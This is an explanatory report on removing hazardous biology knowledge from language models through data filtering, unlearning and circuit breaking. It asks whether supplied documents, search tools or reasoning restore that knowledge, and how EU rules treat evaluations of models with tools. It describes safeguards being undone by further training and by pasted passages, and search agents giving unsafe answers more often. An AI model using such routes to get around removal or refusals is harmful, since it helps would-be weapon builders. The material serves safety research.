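*Deep Ignorance*, the study that found guessing shortcuts in WMDP, tested whether models that lack knowledge can use it when it is supplied. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, trained some models on data that included documents on hazardous biology and others on data without them, keeping everything else the same. They asked the models the same questions twice, first with no source material, M(q), and then with a passage that contained the answer, M(c, q).

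### Models that never read the documents

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained it from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly general web text, with more scientific and instructional material in the last 50 billion.

A language model extracted about 6,000 telltale terms from 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues had collected to represent potentially hazardous biology. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the last stage. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in the last stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

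EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists scores for the whole family. The first two columns below cover WMDP's biology questions, without the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, and then with the options hidden. Guessing scores about 25% on both. (Circuit breaking is a way of altering a finished model, explained below.)

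| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking only | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |

The filtered models did little or no better than chance when the options were hidden, but kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when the options were visible. For the weak filter, that share is (34.0 − 25) / (43.0 − 25), or 50%. The filtered models may have retained some knowledge that helps them recognise right answers, or they may have used shortcuts that the screening missed. O'Brien and colleagues suspect shortcuts in another of their experiments, where multiple-choice scores rose but hidden-option scores didn't.

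General ability barely changed. The weakly filtered model averaged 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, which requires following the whole passage. Scores on the other three tests moved by less than half a point. The LAMBADA gain is probably not a real benefit of filtering, because that score is unstable. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63% to 47% over the last stage of training. Still, there is no sign in these results that filtering harmed the models' reading.

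Filtering also held up fairly well when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. This filtering seems far more durable than Glarou and Jaggi's, where 0.10 million tokens were enough for a filtered model to catch up. However, Glarou and Jaggi's figure is for predicting medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions. In their summary, O'Brien and colleagues claim only resistance to further training, since they don't expect a filter to withstand unlimited training on good data.

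They also tried to teach the models false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with constant references to high-school cell biology. Adding the rewritten papers to the training data had no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. A change of a few points on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has gained or lost knowledge.

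### The same question with the answer on the page

For the paired test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous-biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The open-book version also included the abstract.

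The results chart shows that the filtered models scored close to chance when tested closed-book. With the abstract in the context, the same models scored much higher, close to the unfiltered model's open-book score. Filtering greatly reduced M(q) but left M(c, q) nearly intact.

The small remaining gap may mean that the best answers draw on both stored knowledge and the abstract, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The unfiltered model could also have answered some questions from memory after misreading the abstract, or the filtered models could have struggled with technical words they had rarely seen. The overall scores are consistent with all three explanations.

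The closed-book result probably shows the filter at its best. The researchers drew the abstracts from the same collection that supplied the filter's list of terms, so the filter was especially likely to catch documents on the subjects in the test. A filter whose terms matched the test less closely might leave more knowledge in the model. A model that remembered more would presumably do at least as well when given the abstract, so the open-book result would be no more reassuring.

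### Circuit breaking

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models changed the open-book result. The method trains small add-on components in several layers of the network. The aim is for ordinary text to produce the same activations as before and for hazardous text to produce activations at right angles to the old ones. Two lists of numbers are at right angles if multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives zero, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3), where 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. When the text is hazardous, the later layers then receive activations unlike those they learned to work with. RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, disrupts activations in a similar way.

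This kind of disruption depends on the subject of the text, regardless of whether the answer would come from memory or from the supplied text. An abstract about a virus can trigger it just as a question about the virus can. The filtered models with circuit breaking therefore did badly on the open-book questions, even though they had been given the answer. A model that was only filtered has no mechanism that reacts to the subject, so it reads the abstract like any other text.

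Closed-book scores alone would not have revealed this difference. In the table above, circuit breaking lowers the multiple-choice score more than filtering does, and filtering lowers the hidden-option score more, so a developer who saw only those scores might regard the two methods as interchangeable.

Circuit breaking is also much more fragile. Further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology quickly reversed it but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. None of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every attack. Circuit breaking also reduced general ability somewhat. In the unfiltered model, it lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 55.8% to 50.5%. A variant that also trains the model to withstand interference with its activations avoided most of that loss.

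### How far the test reaches

The open-book test mostly measures reading, because the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract. It resembles pasting in the Tarnwick Lock Museum's history page and asking when the museum opened. The test doesn't include the harder case, in which the model has to combine two pages to work out the year. A filtered model might do well at the first task and fail at the second. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from picking out a stated fact, but it doesn't show how well the model can work out something that no page states.

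The design also makes it hard to draw conclusions about uplift. Anyone who has the abstract and can answer the question without help gains little from the model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that a model which depends on a search tool probably offers limited uplift, since a person could use the tool directly. This argument is convincing for easy questions but less so for harder ones, because the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues all had web search and still scored much higher on written tasks when they also had models. The test can't show whether a filtered model could explain or combine documents that its user didn't understand, which would be more worrying.

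The filtered models also didn't have to find the abstract themselves. O'Brien and colleagues describe the open-book condition as "RAG with perfect retrieval". RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that a search has placed in the context. Here, the context included the abstract without any irrelevant or misleading pages. A real search agent has to choose its own queries, and experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps more with finding pages than with reading them. Filtering might therefore weaken a search agent more than the open-book scores imply, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't test live search, so their study provides no direct evidence on this.

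The models are also much weaker than the ones people use. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. None of the models was later trained to follow instructions, and EleutherAI warns that they often repeat themselves. They couldn't plan a series of searches or write a long argument. A more capable filtered model would very likely make better use of the same abstract, and could probably do more with documents that contain only part of the answer.

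Supplied text might also help an unlearned model recall facts that the text doesn't contain, because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a test that can help distinguish this kind of recall from reading the answer in the text. The test varies the amount of text before each question, the number of solved questions before the new one, and whether the text comes from the removed subject, the material the model was meant to keep, or general Wikipedia articles. If a model starts to answer correctly after text that doesn't include the answer, it can't have copied the answer from that text. The test covers biology and cybersecurity, which makes it closer to dangerous capabilities than most work on unlearning.

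### Would perfect removal be enough?

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better removal method wouldn't solve the problem. It considers exact unlearning, which leaves a model equivalent to one that never trained on the material and so, by definition, removes it as completely as any method can. If such a model can still use a description of the missing subject, the weakness doesn't come from imperfect unlearning.

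Their main example is a model that knows six features (ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping) and three animals built from them. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, while a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger. The model can no longer say what a tiger is, but it still has every feature needed to define one. A user who writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat has restored the concept for as long as the sentence stays in the context. If M is the original model, M′ is the model after removal, and c is the user's description, then

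M′(c, q) ≈ M(q)

The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model would lose the concept of a zebra. Shumailov and colleagues see the same difficulty in real subjects. A developer that wants its model to help with high-school chemistry has to leave that knowledge in, and some of it is also useful for making weapons.

The paper by Shumailov and colleagues offers no experiments, and its argument relies heavily on the model's general ability. The model has to learn a concept from a description and then reason with it, and the paper acknowledges that models can't do this perfectly for every task. The *Deep Ignorance* results support the first, easier step, since the filtered models could use a fact they had just read. Gu and colleagues provide better evidence for the reasoning step. When given the right pages, their models answered questions about renamed people and places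 as well as questions about real ones. The models had never seen the invented names, so the pages had to supply the missing facts, but the models kept all their general knowledge.

A broad filter removes more of the background knowledge a model needs to use the information it is given. After token filtering, a model in Rathi and Radford's study described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A one-sentence definition would hardly be enough for that model, which might need much of a textbook to answer a hard medical question. The argument that supplied information can make up for filtering is therefore strongest when a developer removes a narrow subject from a very capable model. As models get better at learning from context, it should apply to broader removals too.

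Someone also has to supply the description. In the tiger example, the user already knows what a tiger is. An expert could describe a hazardous subject in the same way, but needs the model's help less. A novice would have to find the description first, or use an agent that can find it.

When O'Brien summarised the filtering results in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a reader raised the related objection that a filtered model may still be able to infer the missing knowledge. The small filtered models evidently couldn't infer much, since they scored near chance with the options hidden. But that test doesn't let a model reason before it answers, and a strong reasoning model might do better.

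Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need content filtering, which checks both what users send to a model and what it sends back. They expect these checks to be imperfect, partly because the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on the context. They also consider training a model to treat a subject as off limits instead of removing its knowledge of the subject. That requires the developer to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user can learn from a refusal which ideas are worth pursuing.

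### When failing to use the page is a fault

A developer worried about weapons may want a model to be unable to use a passage about a subject it has unlearned. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, treat this inability as damage. They studied material that a developer must remove for legal reasons but that a user may legitimately supply, such as a chapter of a copyrighted book or the user's own financial records. They call the ability to use removed information when it appears in the prompt "contextual utility".

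Most of their experiments use TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The researchers started with models fine-tuned on the authors' profiles, applied an unlearning method to 5% of the profiles, and asked about the authors in that 5% with and without the relevant fact in the prompt. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

Most of the six unlearning methods tested on two small open models badly damaged the models' ability to use facts supplied in the prompt. RMU was the most effective at making the models forget and among the most damaging. In one example, the prompt stated that an author named Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi and asked where she grew up. After RMU, the model produced meaningless syllables. After NPO, which trains the model to avoid its old answers, it gave Tokyo as the answer.

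Peng and colleagues attribute this to the way unlearning penalises the removed facts. Training the model not to produce an answer from memory also makes it less likely to give that answer when the prompt supplies it. UNDIAL, a method that trains the model towards adjusted answers instead of penalising the old ones, did less harm but also removed less of the knowledge.

The proposed repair adds a third term to what unlearning minimises:

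−λ₁ × error on removed facts + λ₂ × error on other facts + λ₃ × KL(new model's answers with the passage ‖ original model's answers with the passage)

The minus sign means that training raises the error on the removed facts, and the three λs set how much weight each goal gets. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when the new and original models give the same probability to every possible next token. The third term therefore keeps M(c, q) close to what it was while the first makes M(q) worse. The table gives the grader's scores for the three methods the researchers repaired.

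| Model and method | From memory | From memory, after repair | With the fact supplied | With the fact supplied, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

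After the repair, every score with the fact supplied was at least 0.95. The repair slightly weakened forgetting for NPO, whose scores from memory rose by 0.06 on both models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the use of supplied facts can have this effect. In their summary, they also describe the original damage as consistent across methods, but UNDIAL hardly harmed Qwen3-8B, which still scored 0.97.

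In most of these tests, the prompt stated the answer almost word for word. The researchers also tried longer and noisier passages, and passages mixed with conflicting statements. Scores fell, but the repaired models still did much better than the unrepaired ones. Deeb and Roger's warning about testing unlearning on invented facts also applies here.

### Two aims for removal

Someone who removes a book chapter for copyright reasons wants a low M(q) and a high M(c, q). The model shouldn't recite the chapter, but a reader who owns the book should be able to paste the chapter in and get a summary. Someone who removes hazardous knowledge may want both low. Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to the second aim and explicitly set privacy aside.

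Whether the repair counts as a success therefore depends on why the facts were removed. RMU, which Li and colleagues developed to remove hazardous knowledge, left Gemma-2B-IT unable to use supplied facts, and the repair restored that ability almost completely. For a copyright holder, the repaired model is clearly better. If the removed facts were hazardous, the repair would have undone the protection against anyone who had the right document. A closed-book test would barely show the change, because the score from memory rose only from 0.00 to 0.01.

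Blocking a model from using supplied text hinders legitimate work, even when the subject is hazardous. The abstracts in the *Deep Ignorance* test come from scientific papers, and a biologist who pastes one into a model usually has a good reason. If the model then gives a fluent false answer like "Tokyo", it could mislead a researcher who assumes the model used the supplied text. Meaningless syllables are less likely to mislead because they are obviously wrong.

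Some developers may also want to keep a model's ability to use supplied information on hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company hosting its own filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. The model would help a vaccine laboratory without storing the knowledge for everyone else. This resembles the removable virology module in GRAM, except that the knowledge stays outside the network. Restricting the database protects only material that other users can't get elsewhere and paste in themselves, unless the company also checks what they send.

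The developer of an open-weight model controls neither what goes into its context nor any further training. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, data filtering withstood more further training than circuit breaking did, but the filtered model could still use information about the subject when it was supplied in context. Circuit breaking impaired that ability but was easy to reverse.

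## How should evaluations and knowledge removal treat systems with tools?

Developers and researchers disagree about whether removing knowledge from a model is worthwhile if the model can look it up. They mostly argue about data filtering. The answer depends a good deal on whether the developer hosts the model and can check what users send, what the model fetches and what it answers.

### Is filtering worth it if the model can search?

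Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company decided filtering wasn't the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei grants that a model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous subject can't help with it, even if someone gets past its refusals or steals its weights. But Anthropic found that removing only very specific information made fairly little difference to what its models could do, and Wei expects this problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry to get a larger effect that its models became much less useful to scientists. Wei prefers classifiers that screen conversations, partly because the company can easily update them when someone finds a way past them.

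This seems to reverse the positive results that Chen and colleagues published for Anthropic, but the two accounts may be compatible. A 2.9-point drop on a multiple-choice test wouldn't be enough for a company to conclude that its model can't help someone build a weapon.

Wei gave no figures, however, and the claim about tools is a prediction. O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied by asking, among other things, how thorough Anthropic's filters were, whether its tests resembled textbook questions or agents' tasks, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects. The last question bears on the harm to science. For one of their filters, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that contained flagged terms but that a classifier had cleared. O'Brien says that replacing flagged documents with general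 biology avoided most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The harm that Wei describes may therefore depend on how a developer builds the filter, although O'Brien's evidence comes from much weaker models than Anthropic's.

A commenter made a stronger version of Wei's critique. Suppose a filter works perfectly, so that the weights contain nothing about the dangerous subject and the model has lost nothing else. The model could still find the material on the web and reason about it in context. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model not to do it, or monitor the model while it runs. But if those safeguards were good enough to stop the model from using hazardous pages, the developer would no longer need the filter.

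For a hosted model with nearly perfect safeguards, that conclusion seems right, since a check on the model's answers works the same way whether an answer came from memory or a web page. The conclusion is weaker if the safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose they miss 10 of every 1,000 harmful requests, and five of those 10 require the model to recall something that no search turns up. Filtering would then halve the number of successful requests. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that classifiers will ever stop every attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested, but also describes two broad types of attack that its classifiers had remained vulnerable to.

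The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models. In their summary of the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that refusals and input filters are plausibly effective only when users access a model through an interface the developer monitors. Anyone who runs the model privately can switch off the monitoring and train away the refusals, but adding knowledge that was never in the weights takes more work.

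It is uncertain how much more work this takes. O'Brien and colleagues consider 300 million tokens of further training a small amount in absolute terms, and expect that someone who can train a model for 100 steps can also train it for several thousand. They think good training text may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and producing text on a truly hazardous subject might require rarer expertise. But this obstacle mainly affects people who want to retrain the model, since someone who only wants it to read and explain something may need just one document.

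O'Brien and colleagues recommended filtering as one layer among several, and reported that further training combined with supplied passages defeated every defence they tried. By the autumn of 2026, O'Brien had become more critical of filtering and worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution. O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a time but wouldn't hold up as models improved. O'Brien now wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that would stop a model both from learning a dangerous subject and from reasoning about it in context, and describes the science as very hard.

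Wei and O'Brien agree that filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information in documents it can access. They disagree about how much a partial defence is worth. O'Brien has more reason to value one because open-weight developers have few other defences.

### What if a person could have searched too?

This weakness would matter less if a model that relies on a search tool added little for a person who could use the same tool, as O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance*. Their argument is weakest when a task requires choosing among many sources and combining them. Suppose a novice and an agent use the same search engine for a task that depends on finding and correctly judging five pages. The novice gets each page right 60% of the time and the agent 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, the novice gets all five right about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) and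 the agent about 59% (0.9⁵).

SecureBio's results for the ChatGPT agent suggest that such an advantage is real, as do the written tasks in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The laboratory trial gives the footnote more support.

In the same autumn 2026 post, O'Brien called the footnote a mistake that came from thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien can write code without help, but still gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. The footnote covered only what a person could look up. An agent can also do the work that follows, which may help even someone who already has all the information.

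### Giving the knowledge only to vetted users

Some researchers have proposed three ways to keep hazardous knowledge out of the model most people use and supply it separately to those with a good reason to have it.

| Proposal | Where the sensitive knowledge is kept | What a vetted user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted database | In documents outside the network | The ordinary model, with access to the documents |
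| Removable module (GRAM) | In a separate part of the weights | The model with the module left in place |
| Separate branch | In a second model, trained further on the removed documents | The second model |

The database comes from O'Brien and colleagues, and O'Brien suggested the separate branch in the reply to Wei. A developer would train one model on filtered data and make two versions of it. The general version might know biology up to about first-year PhD level, which O'Brien expects would be enough for more than 99% of users. Biologists and other specialists would have to register for the second version.

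These proposals differ in cost. Anthropic considers training a separate frontier model prohibitively expensive. A branch is cheaper because it shares most of its training with the filtered model. But offering every combination of four sensitive subjects would require 15 branches besides the filtered model, while GRAM needs only one training run.

The proposals also differ in what someone could steal. With a database, a thief who took the weights would still get a filtered model. With GRAM, a thief who took the complete model would also get the modules, unless the company stored them separately. But a model with a database has to find the right documents, and the experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge helps with the search. A vaccine researcher might therefore get better help from a module or a branch than from a database.

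All three depend on the company's ability to tell a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. They also don't stop users from finding documents themselves and pasting them in.

### Could a model work out what its developer removed?

A reader of O'Brien's summary objected that a capable enough model might infer what its developer removed, even without a search tool. A user can describe the desired effect without naming a dangerous device or substance, and let the model reason towards it from general science. According to the reader, preventing this would require removing the general science or damaging the model's ability to reason, and either would make the model much less useful. Another commenter pointed out that people invented every existing dangerous technology without instructions for it.

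The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at innovation, but suggested that reconstructing removed knowledge might take less innovation than expected. Filtered training data may still contain "shadows" of that knowledge, such as scientific principles, news reports and scenes in novels. Suppose a filter deletes every page that gives the Tarnwick museum's opening year, but leaves an article about the mayor who opened it and a list of mayors' terms. A model that has stored both can narrow the date to a few years.

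If the filter had also removed those pages, the model couldn't have worked out the date by reasoning, because general history doesn't determine when a small museum opened. Much practical laboratory knowledge is similar. People first acquired it by running experiments and seeing what failed, and a model that can only reason can't repeat that process. It might get further if a user reported results back to it, or if it had access to automated equipment.

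This argument applies more strongly to hacking, since a model can often test its ideas directly on the software it is attacking. GPT-6 Astra found flaws that nobody had reported, so no filter could have removed documents about them. The reader's 2025 remark about innovation is out of date, at least for hacking. A developer could still filter general material on how to find and exploit flaws, but much of that material also helps programmers fix them.

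The available experiments give the argument little support, although they hardly test it. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. If models got better at filling in the gaps as they grew, it should have had less. But neither their small models nor the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had a chance to reason at length. O'Brien has wanted to study filtering at different scales but lacked the computing power. The most useful evidence would come from a strong reasoning model trained on filtered data and given plenty of time to think.

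### Search also changes how willing a model is to help

A search tool can also affect whether a model agrees to a harmful request. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four small open models. Each model answered harmful requests by itself, with documents found by using the request as a search query, and as an agent that could decide whether to search and what to look for. The researchers also trained two of the agents to answer ordinary factual questions better. The table shows the percentage of responses that another language model judged unsafe, across 313 requests from the StrongREJECT set.

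| Model | No search | Request used as the query | Agent | Agent after training on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | Not tested |
| Mistral-NeMo 8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | Not tested |

Three of the four models gave unsafe responses more often as agents, while the largest Qwen model hardly changed. All four gave unsafe responses more often when the software automatically added search results. Search made little difference on another set, made up of prompts designed to get around refusals, because most of the models already complied with the large majority of them.

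Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent becomes less likely to refuse because its task is to find sources and summarise them. It may start with a harmless aim, such as explaining the legal consequences of a crime, and then repeat harmful details from the pages it fetches. Unsafe responses were most common when at least one of the agent's queries was unsafe. This doesn't prove that searching caused the unsafe responses, since a model already inclined to comply is also more likely to search for harmful material.

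The agents seem mainly to have become more willing to give unsafe responses. The judge assessed whether a response was unsafe but not whether its details were right, so a higher rate doesn't mean that the agents had become more capable of causing harm. The retrieved pages also explain only part of the increase. Removing unsafe documents from the trained 7B agent's search results lowered its rate of unsafe responses only from 36.3% to 35.2%, while blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 31.1%.

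Zhan and colleagues got much better results by training the agent on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests, rewarding it for safe, helpful answers and for safe queries. The 7B agent's rate fell to 0.2%, and its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 54.9%. It searched in response to only 4.9% of the harmful requests, down from 68.6%. The 3B agent improved less, with a rate of 15.0%.

These are small models from 2024 that searched an old copy of Wikipedia, so the size of the effect may differ for current models on the open web. The results still give developers a reason not to assume that a refusal rate measured without search will hold once they add it. They also fit O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering can remove precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but in other researchers' experiments, models trained without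 toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. So a filter that removes a model's knowledge of virology won't necessarily make it refuse a harmful virology request when it has a search tool.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could create large-scale risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules applied to new models from August 2, 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

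The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, applies to models and not to the systems built from them. However, companies that sign it agree to consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and to treat access to tools as a possible source of risk. Copies of a model with different tools count as different versions under the glossary, and a risk assessment generally has to cover all the versions that together create the risk.

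The most specific requirement is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. Developers must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, as well as the model's "expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model work as an agent. The expected use context includes tools the developer is planning or considering, and tools already used with similar models if the developer can't rule out a similar use.

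An open-weight developer can hardly rule out users giving the model web search, so a low closed-book score after filtering seems unlikely to satisfy this requirement by itself. Matching potential attackers is also difficult because they may vary widely in technical ability, expertise and computing power, as the UK AI Security Institute notes.

The elicitation requirement is meant to capture the most a model could do in realistic use, which a developer needs to know for a release decision. Developers can meet it without repeating the test with tools removed, so the score may still mix memory with retrieval. The chapter's definition of a sound evaluation includes running tests under different conditions as an example of good practice, and a run without search would fit. Keeping test questions out of the training data is another example, but the definition doesn't mention answers that a model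 finds online during a test.

The chapter requires safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as further training, given how the developer releases the model. Its list of possible safeguards includes filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users, so the code allows most of the competing proposals. However, its example of filtering is removing data that could give a model undesirable tendencies, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works less well for tendencies than for knowledge.

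The code also requires companies to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one already judged safe. This access lets evaluators study a model's capabilities separately from its refusals, which matters more if search makes models less likely to refuse.

Developers' own rules can also cover tools, as OpenAI's framework does. When Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, in a decision that O'Brien and colleagues quote, it was concerned with whether the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy weapons. That wording applies equally whether the model recalls the information or retrieves it.

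The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code's elicitation requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible limits on output length in hacking tests and repeated attempts in some CBRN tests. These practices give the model more chances to succeed, but they don't show how much of its success depended on search.

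When O'Brien and colleagues published their study in August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their models' training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.
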